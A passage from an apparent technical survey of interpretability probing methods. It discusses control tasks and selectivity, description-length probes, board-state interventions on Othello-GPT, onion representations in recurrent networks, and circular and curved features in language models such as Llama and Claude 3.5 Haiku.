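Language researchers had already recognised that a probe can learn a task itself instead of reading out what the network encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

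| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any labelling. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

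The idea also applies to relabelling, although no published study seems to have tried it on Othello. Player-relative labels swap black and white on every second move. As a control, a researcher could decide at random, once for each move number, whether to swap the colours. These labels would be as fixed and computable as "mine" and "theirs", but unrelated to the rules. The exclusive-or derivation implies that a linear probe should do only slightly better on them than on black and white. A large nonlinear probe might learn them, since the network encodes the move number, and its score would show how much computation the probe can add.

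Later work questioned how to interpret control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one random label makes the task unlike natural language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that success on a control task can only come from the probe. It replaced the trained model with a random one, and control accuracy fell substantially for all three of its probing methods, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

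The method is still used, in versions designed for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which of a language model's hidden states lead to success. Some positions in the text have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes the link to individual questions. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on the other. The same shuffle would suit Othello, where the move number alone predicts how full the board is.

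### Description length

Voita and Titov proposed a different remedy in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way is to send the labels in blocks. The sender and the receiver train the same probe on the blocks sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next one. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well compresses the early blocks poorly, so the total number of bits reflects how many examples it needs as well as its final accuracy. They tested a probe that had scored badly on selectivity, using Hewitt and Liang's data, and reported that their measure doesn't require the careful tuning of probe settings that selectivity does.

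Measuring in bits also lets us count the length of the target's definition, which answers part of the opening objection. As a made-up example, suppose we want to send the colours of 100,000 discs, with black and white equally common. If a linear probe can only guess the colours, sending them takes about 100,000 bits. If a probe predicts mine and theirs with 99% accuracy, sending them takes about 8,000 bits, plus the bits needed to train the probe and perhaps 20 bits for the rule that swaps the colours on alternate moves. A rule that chose at random whether to swap the colours on each of 59 moves would take 59 bits to state and would shorten the message by almost nothing. An artificial target that copies a probe's answers would need all the probe's weights in its definition, and the receiver would still not have the colours.

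### Three tests beyond the probe

A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a direction for the target, but not how much of the activations the target explains. Kutluozen and colleagues add three tests of the latter for networks whose inputs come from a known set of variables.

Reverse predictivity is the share of the activations' variance explained by a regression that predicts the activations from the variables. Spectral concentration measures how closely the activations' directions of greatest variance follow the variables. The third test is to train a probe under one condition and apply it under another, such as a different drawing style, where the variables have the same meaning.

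Kutluozen and colleagues used the simulation described earlier to compare networks that a linear probe could read equally well, with an R² of 1.000. Reverse R² was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for an untrained network. In the untrained network, the variables were readable but made up a small part of what the activations contained.

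They also tested real image models on drawings of four people and two animals, which they rendered once as a sea scene and once as a western. The table compares how well DINOv3, one of those models, and an untrained copy of it encode the 12 position coordinates.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe, R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse predictivity, R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse predictivity as a share of the maximum for 12 variables | 0.31 | 0.04 |
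| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation when the probe moves to the other drawing style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Training changes scores on the added tests proportionally much more than it changes the ordinary probe's score. Still, the positions account for less than a third of the most that any 12 variables could explain. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that a high probe score alone doesn't show that a model organises its activations around the probed variables.

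Their results also depend on how they encoded the variables. They compared trained and untrained models on three standard image sets, using three encodings of the factors behind each image, such as angle, size and shape. The sign of the difference in reverse R² between trained and untrained models was the same under all three encodings for four of the six combinations of transformer and image set, but changed for the other two.

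| Trained minus untrained, reverse R² | Angles as points on a circle, categories left out | Every factor as a rank | Angles on a circle, with a column for each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 on 3D Shapes | −0.56 | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| CLIP on MPI3D | +0.06 | −0.21 | −0.42 |

Depending on how the factors are encoded, a researcher would report that training moved the activations towards or away from them. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore say that such a comparison is defined only for a stated set of factors in a stated encoding. A low score also has several possible causes, because both tests of variance underrate variables whose directions are weak or overlapping and variables that lie along a curve.

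They suggest applying the tests to Othello board probes but don't do so. Reverse predictivity should favour player-relative labels over colour labels. In the simple model of colour as a product of two signs, the average activation is the same for black and white discs, so colour explains none of the variance, while ownership explains part of it. But these tests can't replace the conditions on a target, because the residual stream itself, used as the target, would explain all of the variance and pass every test.

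### A protocol

The steps below combine these safeguards for a study of a game. They also apply to other data if you replace "game" with whatever unit keeps related items together.

1. List the candidate targets before fitting any probe to them, with the reason for each. Include the original labels. For each candidate, write the program that computes it, the context variable it depends on and the simple features that will set its floor.
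2. Divide the games into three sets, for fitting, choosing and confirming. Keep all positions from a game in the same set.
3. Fit the same kind of probe to every candidate, with the same range of layers and weight penalties. Fit the floor decoders and at least one meaningless relabelling on the same games.
4. Compare the candidates on the second set by their share of the headroom, and choose one target, one layer and one penalty.
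5. Score that choice once on the third set. If it fails and the search resumes, those games have become part of the search, and the next confirmation needs new ones.
6. Repeat the confirmation on a network that someone trained separately, with new probes but the same target.
7. Report every candidate, including the failures, and the order in which the ideas arose.

*How High Is 0.6?* follows the middle steps. It uses 60% of 1,000 games for fitting, 20% for choosing the layer and the decoders, and 20% for a single final score. It also recommends deciding on the target, the simple features and the full input before looking at probe scores. Kniazev and Fijalkow's study of Sudoku illustrates the last step by reporting the target that failed along with the two that succeeded, which lets readers see how much searching preceded a score of 100%.

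The protocol shows that the target is linearly decodable and that this result isn't an artifact of searching over candidate targets. It doesn't show whether the network uses the target, which requires interventions to test.

### Fresh models

Testing on a second network matters because a target can fit the accidents of one training run. *MetaOthello* provides suitable networks, along with their probes and training data. It trained one network on each of four games, using 20 million playthroughs per network, and all four predict legal moves almost as well as possible. Nanda and colleagues had published the player-relative labels years earlier, so nobody could have fitted them to these networks.

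Testing on Othello variants is more demanding than repeating the test on ordinary Othello. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped row. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear from the board instead of changing colour, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. In Iago, the rules are unchanged but each token stands for a different square.

Linear probes for player-relative labels worked in all of these variants. DelFlank is the most informative case because its discs, like chess pieces, never change colour. Black and white would therefore be easier to store, but the symmetry argument still predicts player-relative labels, so the probes' success there supports that argument.

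The floor has to be recalculated for each variant, because a score of 95% would mean different things in ordinary Othello and DelFlank. In Othello, a square is occupied if its token has appeared, but in DelFlank the disc may have since disappeared, and someone may have played there again. Colour, however, is easier to guess from the moves in DelFlank, because any disc still on a square has the colour of whoever last played there.

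*MetaOthello* has limits as a confirmation. It describes board probes only for mine, yours and empty, so measuring the gain from relabelling would require adding probes for black and white. All its networks share one architecture and one random seed. The network that Hazineh and colleagues trained from new random weights is better evidence on whether the result depends on the seed. None of the *MetaOthello* variants treats the two players differently. Training a network on a game in which Black's moves flip discs and White's moves delete them would test whether the player-relative labels fail when the symmetry that justifies them is broken.

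## Testing which variable the network uses

A high probe score for "mine" and "theirs" doesn't show that Othello-GPT uses those labels to choose its moves. To test whether it does, researchers change the stored board partway through the computation and check whether the predicted moves fit the new board, much as the Sudoku study did with its row, column and box directions. These edits work well on Othello-GPT, but most of them can't distinguish a network that uses black and white from one that uses mine and theirs.

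### Two ways to edit the board

Li and colleagues edited the board through their nonlinear probe. They picked a square, chose a new state for it, and changed the activation vector x in small steps that brought the probe's answer closer to that state:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error measured against the edited board, and α is the step size. The procedure is the same as training a probe, except that the probe's weights stay fixed and the activations change. Li and colleagues edited only the vector at the latest move, starting at a chosen layer and repeating the edit after every later layer.

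Nanda and colleagues replaced this search with the addition x′ = x + αd at each layer. The vector d is the linear probe's direction for one label on one square, such as "mine on D4", and is the same in every position. To give an opponent's disc to the player about to move, they added the "mine" vector for its square. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" vector.

Both groups used sets of 1,000 test cases, each with a partial game, a square and a new state for that square. If N moves are legal on the edited board, they take the network's N most probable moves and count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from those N. Nanda and colleagues report these averages per case.

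| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent on the nonlinear probe | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Every illegal move among the N chosen displaces a legal one, so each wrong choice counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 errors over 1,000 cases means 50 wrongly chosen moves, so at least 95% of the cases had none. The nonlinear method chose 60 wrong moves, and the difference is small enough to be chance. On erasing, vector addition chose 10 wrong moves and the nonlinear method 55, so vector addition is probably better there.

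Li and colleagues also tested boards that legal play can never reach. Their edits cut the average error from 2.59 to 0.06 on these boards and from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable ones. The network can't have memorised moves for positions that never occur, so it must be applying some general procedure to the board it stores.

Late in the game, the network sometimes finds the right moves before it works out the full board, so it might not need the board at that stage. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 cases from after move 30, and vector addition reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. The board therefore still affects the moves late in the game, even if the network also has a shortcut.

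### Which layers to edit

Editing a single layer is often not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but the probe read its original colour again after the sixth. The attention heads still collect information from the vectors at earlier moves, which the edit didn't touch. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the network stopped undoing it.

Li and colleagues got the fewest errors by editing the last five layers. They suggest that starting earlier disturbs layers that don't yet represent the board reliably, while starting much later leaves too few layers to compute moves from the edited board.

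Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still read information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream before the edit, or that the network may repair itself. Other researchers had seen such repair in language models and named it the Hydra effect. Nanda had found hints of it in Othello-GPT, which was trained with dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which encourages the network to develop backups. When he changed one internal value, the last MLP lowered the score of a certain move by less than before.

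Because of this repair, a failed edit at one layer is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the edited variable. Editing every layer overcomes the repair, but it doesn't show where the network reads the board.

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time to find where the network uses the board state. They trained a map from boards to activations and used it to replace the activation vector at one layer with one for a different board. Edits in the middle layers changed the predicted moves, mostly early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probes decoded the board there about as well as anywhere.

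*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a student report by Baldwin from the University of Chicago, describes a more drastic edit. Baldwin trained a new network on 5 million random games, built a vector from the board of a different game, and overwrote the whole residual stream with it after one layer. The board probes were most accurate at layer 6, but the predictions fit the new board best when the edit came after layer 4 or 5, so the layer with the best probe score is not always the best place to edit.

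### Why a successful edit fits both labellings

Suppose Black is about to move and there is a black disc on E4. Turning that disc white and changing it from "mine" to "theirs" produce the same board with the same legal moves. We can tell the two descriptions apart only by comparing Black's turns with White's.

| Edit | On Black's turn | On White's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a black disc white | mine becomes theirs | theirs becomes mine |
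| Change a disc from mine to theirs | black becomes white | white becomes black |

A successful edit at any one move confirms that the network uses a stored board but doesn't show which labels it uses. Hazineh and colleagues' test has this limit because it compares two boards after the same number of moves, when the same player is normally about to move.

The edits by Li and colleagues covered both players' turns, but they don't choose between the labels either, because the nonlinear probe adjusts the edit to the turn. In the earlier notation, the colour c is m × s, where m is who owns the disc and s is whose turn it is. Suppose the network stores m along a direction v and s along a perpendicular direction u, and the probe recovers the colour by multiplying the two readings. The change to x that raises c fastest is then along

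s v + m u

The part s v points towards "mine" on Black's turn and towards "theirs" on White's. Gradient descent through a black/white probe therefore makes the correct mine/theirs edit on every turn, even though neither the probe nor the researcher uses those labels. We would expect the same success whether the network encodes ownership linearly or colour nonlinearly.

### One vector on both players' turns

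Adding a vector that means "black" has the same effect as adding one that means "mine" on Black's turns, and the opposite effect on White's turns. Adding one fixed vector on both players' turns can therefore test which of the two variables the network uses.

Nanda and colleagues took their vectors from a single probe trained on all positions, so they added the same vector whichever player was about to move. They don't report errors separately for each player's turns, but the average of 0.10 errors limits how many edits could have failed. If their "mine" vector actually meant "black", adding it on White's turn would leave a black disc black, and the predictions would keep the roughly 2.7 errors they have without an edit. This could have happened in at most 0.10/2.723 of the cases, or about 4%. Unless almost all the cases came from one player's turns, the same vector turned discs black on Black's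 turns and white on White's.

*MetaOthello* repeated the vector edits on new networks, each trained on two of the paper's game variants. In DelFlank, the variant where absolute colours would be easier to store, vectors from a probe for ordinary Othello changed the encoded board nearly as well as vectors from a DelFlank probe.

Baldwin's whole-board replacement is potentially a stronger test. The new vector contains only what a probe for mine, theirs and empty can read, so it should erase any separate record of absolute colour or whose turn it is. In Baldwin's example, the network still ranked the legal moves above the illegal ones, though less cleanly than usual. Baldwin combined every position in one game with every position in another, so about half of the combinations should have put a board from one player's turn into a sequence that ended on the other's, but the results are averaged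 by layer and not split by turn. The total of roughly 28,000 edits is also about what a single pair of games would give, with 59 × 59 combinations at each of eight layers. Attention heads could have restored some of the erased information from earlier moves.

### Editing the turn signal

Another test is to reverse s, the network's signal for whose turn it is, and leave m unchanged for every disc. Since c = m × s, this reverses the colour of every disc, so a nonlinear probe for black and white should output the whole board with its colours swapped. The effect on the predicted moves depends on what the network stores and on when the edit takes place.

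| Time of the edit | If the network uses mine and theirs | If the network uses black and white |
|---|---|---|
| Before the board is complete | Later layers build a board with mine and theirs swapped, and the predictions become the other player's legal moves | The stored colours stay the same, and the predictions become the other player's legal moves |
| After the board is complete | The predictions stay the same | The predictions become the other player's legal moves |

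Baldwin ran the early version of this test. A linear probe for the next player was more than 99% accurate, and its "black to play" and "white to play" directions were nearly opposite. Adding the "black to play" direction after layer 1, when White was about to move, didn't change the decoded board immediately, but over the next few layers the board re-formed with mine and theirs swapped. This matches the prediction in the table for a network that uses those labels.

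In Baldwin's first example, the predictions after the edit were nearly all legal moves for Black, but two illegal moves received as much probability as the legal ones. Over many such edits, Baldwin measured the total probability on illegal moves, which was about 0.7 without the edit. Editing after layer 1 consistently lowered this total, except in the first few moves of the game. In later layers, Baldwin had to add a larger multiple of the vector to change the predictions.

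That growing resistance also fits a network that uses mine and theirs, because such a network should need the turn signal less once it has worked out who owns each disc. But if its predictions no longer depended on the signal, even a large push should have no effect. Large pushes still have an effect in later layers, which could mean that the network's board representation wasn't yet complete or that the push disturbed other information. A cleaner experiment would make a normal-sized edit after the representation is complete, then check both the predicted moves and a nonlinear black/white probe. No one seems to have published this experiment.

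*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) edited a turn signal in a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play a board game. Pushing the middle-layer activations along a turn direction left the model's answer unchanged, while random pushes of the same size disrupted it. The turn edit probably had no effect because the middle layers at the answer position didn't yet hold the information that determined the move, under any labels. This explanation is simpler than treating the result as another case of the late edit in the table, which it may resemble. In the same study, copying the entire vector at the answer position from a different board also had no effect at layers 13, 17 or 21 of 28. At layer 25, the copy switched the answer to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the copy.

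The method also works for other context variables. *MetaOthello* trained networks on two games at once and gave them openings that are legal in both but lead to different boards. Editing a network's representation of which game it was playing determined which rules it applied, and a matched control edit did not.

### Removing the player-relative directions

A network could use the mine/theirs directions and also keep another copy of the board elsewhere. Nanda proposed a test for this in his 2023 post, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* later reported one. When the researchers removed the directions their probe used, a retrained probe's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%.

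The probes read the residual stream at the end of layer 5, the sixth of eight layers, and give one of three answers for each square. The appendix describing the test doesn't name the answers, but the paper's other probes and its decision trees use mine, yours and empty. A probe's answers depend only on the differences between its three weight vectors, so two directions per square contain everything it uses. The researchers zeroed the activations along those directions before retraining.

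The 33% is below the roughly 47% that a probe should score by always answering "empty". If the researchers weighted the three answers equally, a constant guess would score 33%, and the result would mean the new probe had learned nothing.

Even so, removing a probe's directions usually leaves part of the feature behind. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", the probe for "cat" has weights (1, −0.75), and removing that direction leaves 60% of the length of the "cat" vector, which a new probe could still use. The equal-means theorem lets us check for such a remainder by comparing the classes' average activations after the removal.

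The test covers one layer and, most likely, one set of labels. It can't rule out a separate nonlinear code for black and white. Testing for one would require removing only the difference between "mine" and "theirs" on each square, then training a nonlinear probe for colour. If that probe depends on ownership and turn, it should still identify the empty squares but do no better than chance on the colours, for an accuracy of about 73%. Accuracy that stayed near 98% would show that the network stores the colours in some other way. The appendix reports only probe scores, so it doesn't show whether the network could still predict legal moves without these directions.

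### Where board edits go wrong

An edit can change squares that the researcher meant to leave alone. In one of Baldwin's examples, flipping the disc on A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves, but the edit also turned B2 black on the network's stored board, and the legal move B4 lost most of its probability. The probe's directions for neighbouring squares overlap. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the network stores the squares that way or the probe had learned that neighbouring discs tend to go together. Adding a probe's weights to the activations generally carries this risk, because the network may write the feature along a different direction.

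Li and colleagues tried to prevent such side effects by penalising changes to the probe's predictions for the other squares, but this didn't clearly help. In this comparison, their edits produced 0.22 errors per case without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on its strength.

The strength of the edit also matters. Nanda had to adjust it from case to case, while *MetaOthello* used one fixed strength at all eight layers but warns that this may be more than necessary. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* tried ten strengths per edited square on every test case. If it kept the best result for each case, its near-zero errors show that some strength works, but not that a researcher could choose it without knowing the correct moves. A very strong edit can also push the activations outside their usual range, where the network's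 behaviour may have little to do with how it normally works.

The scoring can also hide incomplete edits. Nanda found that newly legal moves tended to get lower probabilities than moves that were legal from the start. In an unedited game, legal moves had a log-probability of about −2 (14%) and illegal ones about −11 (0.002%). A newly legal move with a log-probability of −4 (2%) would still rank above the illegal moves and so count as a complete success.

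Baldwin's clearest failure involved a bias deliberately added to the games. Each simulated player preferred one corner of the board and made the move closest to it 80% of the time. A probe on a network trained on these games identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 93% on the network trained on unbiased games, probably because the positions of the discs already reveal the corner. The difference suggested that the network trained on biased games might store the preference itself.

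Edits to that preference only partly worked. Baldwin could make a move near the top right the most likely one for a player who preferred the top left, but the originally favoured move stayed more likely than the other legal moves. No edit strength reversed the preference completely, and stronger edits gave all moves similar probabilities, legal or not. The edits also changed the decoded board immediately, but later layers restored it. The network may not use a separate signal for the preferred corner, or it may use one that the probe failed to separate from the discs.

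## Encodings that stay nonlinear after relabelling

Othello-GPT's representation of the board was the standard example of a nonlinear encoding until Nanda showed that it is linear under different labels. Anyone who now claims that another network encodes something nonlinearly has to show that changing the labels would not make that encoding linear too.

### What the claim requires

The claim that an encoding stays nonlinear after relabelling only makes sense for a stated family of targets, because a contrived enough target makes any readable encoding look linear. For a network that memorises a list of words, the family might contain the word at each position, each pair of neighbouring words and the number of times each word occurs. Affine versions of these targets don't need separate tests, since a linear probe scores the same on them.

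To show that an encoding stays nonlinear after relabelling, a researcher must first show that linear probes fail on every target in the family, for reasons other than poor training or too little data. A nonlinear probe must also recover the information from the same activations and beat the baseline, because otherwise the information may be missing. Even then, the nonlinear probe may be combining two facts that the network stores linearly, as turned out to be the case for Othello. The researcher therefore also needs interventions showing that the network itself reads the encoding in the proposed nonlinear way.

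"Nonlinear" can describe two kinds of encoding. In the weaker kind, a feature needs several dimensions, but a linear map can still pick it out from the rest of the activations. Olah counts such features as linear. In the stronger kind, no subspace (a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent) holds the feature separately from the others.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

The best candidate for the stronger case comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and store their memory of it in a single vector, the hidden state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat a list. The network receives up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a start marker, and must output the tokens in the same order, with each output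 becoming its next input. Even the smallest network, with a hidden state of 48 numbers, repeated 95% of unseen lists without a mistake.

Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the list to have its own subspace. To test this, they used a version of distributed alignment search that also learns which dimensions belong to which position. They copied the subspaces for some positions from one list's hidden state to another's and checked whether the network then output the mixed list. This worked only in the large networks. When they instead used a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, it also worked in the medium-sized networks but failed in the smallest.

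The networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden state, suggested another explanation. In the largest network, different gates shut sharply at different positions, which reserves separate dimensions for separate positions. In the network with 64 numbers in its hidden state, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered more weakly than the one before.

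A toy model in the paper shows how a network can use this. It multiplies each token's vector by 0.4 times the previous strength and adds everything up:

h = x₁ + 0.4 x₂ + 0.16 x₃ + 0.064 x₄ + …

Suppose the list is b, a, a, c, and the vectors for a, b and c are perpendicular and have length 1. The network recovers the list by repeatedly removing the strongest token.

| Step | Reading for a | Reading for b | Reading for c | Output | Amount removed |
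|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.064 | b | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.064 | a | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.064 | a | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 | c | 0.064 |

At each step the output layer picks the token with the largest reading. The network receives that token as its next input and subtracts it at the right strength, which exposes the next one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. The strength must shrink by a factor below one half from each token to the next, so that the later tokens together can't outweigh an earlier one, even if they are identical.

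To see why a linear probe can't read the second token, consider lists of a fixed length that use only a and b. The two readings always add up to the same total, so all the hidden states lie on one straight line. The reading for a then shows whether the second token is a:

| Position of a in the list | Reading for a | Is the second token a? |
|---|---|---|
| neither first nor second | 0 to 0.27 | no |
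| second, not first | 0.4 to 0.67 | yes |
| first, not second | 1 to 1.27 | no |
| first and second | 1.4 to 1.67 | yes |

The correct answer changes three times along the line, but a linear probe's prediction can change only once, so the probe can't be accurate. By the equal-means theorem, it can still beat a constant guess, because the average reading is higher when the second token is *a*.

Csordás and colleagues used a different edit to test for layers in the trained networks. To replace the token at position j, they added to the hidden state the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, multiplied by a strength that depends only on j. They learned the vectors and the strength formula with the network fixed. They also trained probes to decode the whole list from the hidden state. Their layered probe picks out the strongest token, subtracts it and repeats. The table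 gives accuracy in per cent.

| Hidden size | Linear edit, single tokens | Linear edit, pairs | Layered edit | Linear probe | Two-layer probe | Layered probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 | 1 | 2 | 92 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 | 1 | 4 | 97 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 | 31 | 55 | 100 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 | 89 | 98 | 100 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

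The two-layer probe fails on the small networks almost as badly as the linear probe. The network still repeats 97% of lists correctly at size 64, so its hidden state must contain the list, but a researcher who compared only these two probes would conclude that the list had been lost. When a network's output depends this directly on the target, the network's own accuracy is a better check on whether the hidden state contains the target.

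A control shows that the linear methods can work on small hidden states. Csordás and colleagues trained networks that didn't receive their own outputs during repetition, so they couldn't remove tokens from the hidden state one at a time. One such network, with a hidden state of 64 numbers, solved the task perfectly. The linear edit for pairs worked 95% of the time and a linear probe scored 89%, while the layered edit worked only 41% of the time.

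The layered edit also works on large networks that give each position its own subspace, so its success doesn't establish a layered code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the gates close in order in every network, so their formula, which has a separate decay for each dimension, can imitate either arrangement. The case for a layered code in the small networks also rests on the failure of the linear edits and probes.

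A better-chosen target makes the toy model's code linear. For each of the 30 tokens, the target is a sum that includes 1 if the token is in first place, 0.4 if it is in second place, 0.16 if it is in third place, and so on. These discounted counts are the readings in the table, so a linear probe recovers them perfectly. They determine the whole list, and a program can compute them from the input in one line. This relabelling is therefore legitimate by the standards used to choose "mine" and "theirs".

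The relabelling might not work on the trained networks, where the strength can fall at a different rate in each dimension. Csordás and colleagues used only the tokens as targets. Even if it worked, no part of the memory would hold the third token separately from the others, and a researcher would still need to know that token's strength to edit it. So relabelling could overturn the claim that no linear probe can read the memory, but not the claim that the positions share the same directions.

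The authors didn't check whether transformers use such codes, and they note that onion representations suit only memories that the network reads in a fixed order. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested a transformer for a related code, in which attention heads would record a token's position in the length of the vector they write. The length correlated only weakly with position (absolute correlation at most 0.31), and the vectors instead followed a smooth curve in two dimensions. The test covered only position, so a transformer could still encode other information in magnitude.

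### Days and months on a circle

A probe that reads out one number can fail on an encoding that lies on a curve, even if the encoding has no layers. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional features. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they fall into two groups that are statistically independent or are never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts. Dog breeds, each with its own direction, are an example of parts that never occur together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

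Weekdays spaced evenly around a circle are irreducible. However we turn the axes, a day's horizontal coordinate limits its vertical coordinate to at most two values, so the coordinates aren't independent. Whether values on a circle are reducible depends on how many there are and how often each occurs. Four equally common seasons spaced evenly around a circle would be reducible, because they form the corners of a square. When the square's sides line up with the axes, each season has its own pair of signs, and the signs are independent, just as ownership and turn were in the simple model of Othello.

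Activations from a real network never fit the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. They test for independence using the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. They test for features that are never active together using the largest share of points that can fall in a narrow band around a single line. They grouped similar directions from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and applied both measures to them. The clusters for days, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined score. The researchers had already picked out these clusters by eye, so the ranking is mainly a check on the measures.

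Engels and colleagues then tested whether language models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions right but only 29 of 49 weekday questions. For each question, they moved the input month or day to another point on its circle and replaced everything else at that token with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer nearly as much as copying the whole activation vector from a question about the other month or day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. GPT-2 has the same circles but got only 10 of the 144 month questions right, so a circle can exist without helping on this task.

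A linear probe can easily predict the cosine and sine of the angle, as it could for digits. The one target it fails on is a single number for the day or month, and few researchers would call that the only reasonable description of a weekday. Engels and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their features are linear in the sense that a low-dimensional subspace contains them, and nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. Relabelling therefore lets the probe succeed but doesn't affect their main claim, that the two coordinates work as one unit.

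Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, question what that unit does. If a model computed "six months after August" by rotating the month around its circle, the circle should appear where the model combines the two inputs. Llama-3.1-8B combines them in layer 18, at the last token of the question. Circular probes found the input month's circle at the month's own token, but they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

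When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds ordinary numbers. August is month 8, so it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the activations that holds the answer from the prompt "6+8=" into a month question, and the model answered "February" about as reliably as it answers month questions on its own. Copying from a month question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The copied activations distinguished 9 from 21, although both stand for September. Some month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, still produced the correct sum when their activations were copied into an addition prompt.

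The running total is therefore a better target than the answer month for a probe at layer 18, and it carries more information. But switching to that target doesn't make the code one-dimensional, because the total itself lies on circles. Probes trained only on addition found circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Moving activations along these circles changed the answers, but only after the researchers stretched the circles to ten times their usual size. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully control the later layers.

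The two studies are compatible. Engels and colleagues edited the input month at its own token in early layers, so their results show that the model reads the month from a circle, and it could then convert the month to a number. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, while Engels and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so other models might compute with the 12-month circle directly.

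### Counting characters on a curve

In the next case a linear probe succeeds, and the evidence that the encoding is curved comes from how the network uses it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model's input tokens don't include character counts. It has to count the characters on the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit.

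The researchers first tried linear probes for single numbers and made little progress. They later realised they had probed for quantities the model doesn't store cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They also hadn't expected the line width to appear only at the tokens that end a line. Sparse features led them to the right quantities, starting with the number of characters since the last line break.

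A linear probe after layer 1 predicts this character count with an R² of 0.985, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 characters if the counts are evenly spread from 1 to 150. A set of 150 classifiers, one for each count, had the same typical error, so accuracy alone gives no reason to suspect that the encoding is curved.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, more distant ones point partly in opposite directions, and still more distant ones become similar again. Ten sparse features divide up the curve, each responding to its own range of counts, with wider ranges at higher counts. Deleting the curve's main dimensions hurt the model's predictions mostly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average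 activation for one count with that for another, only within these six dimensions, changed where the model broke a line.

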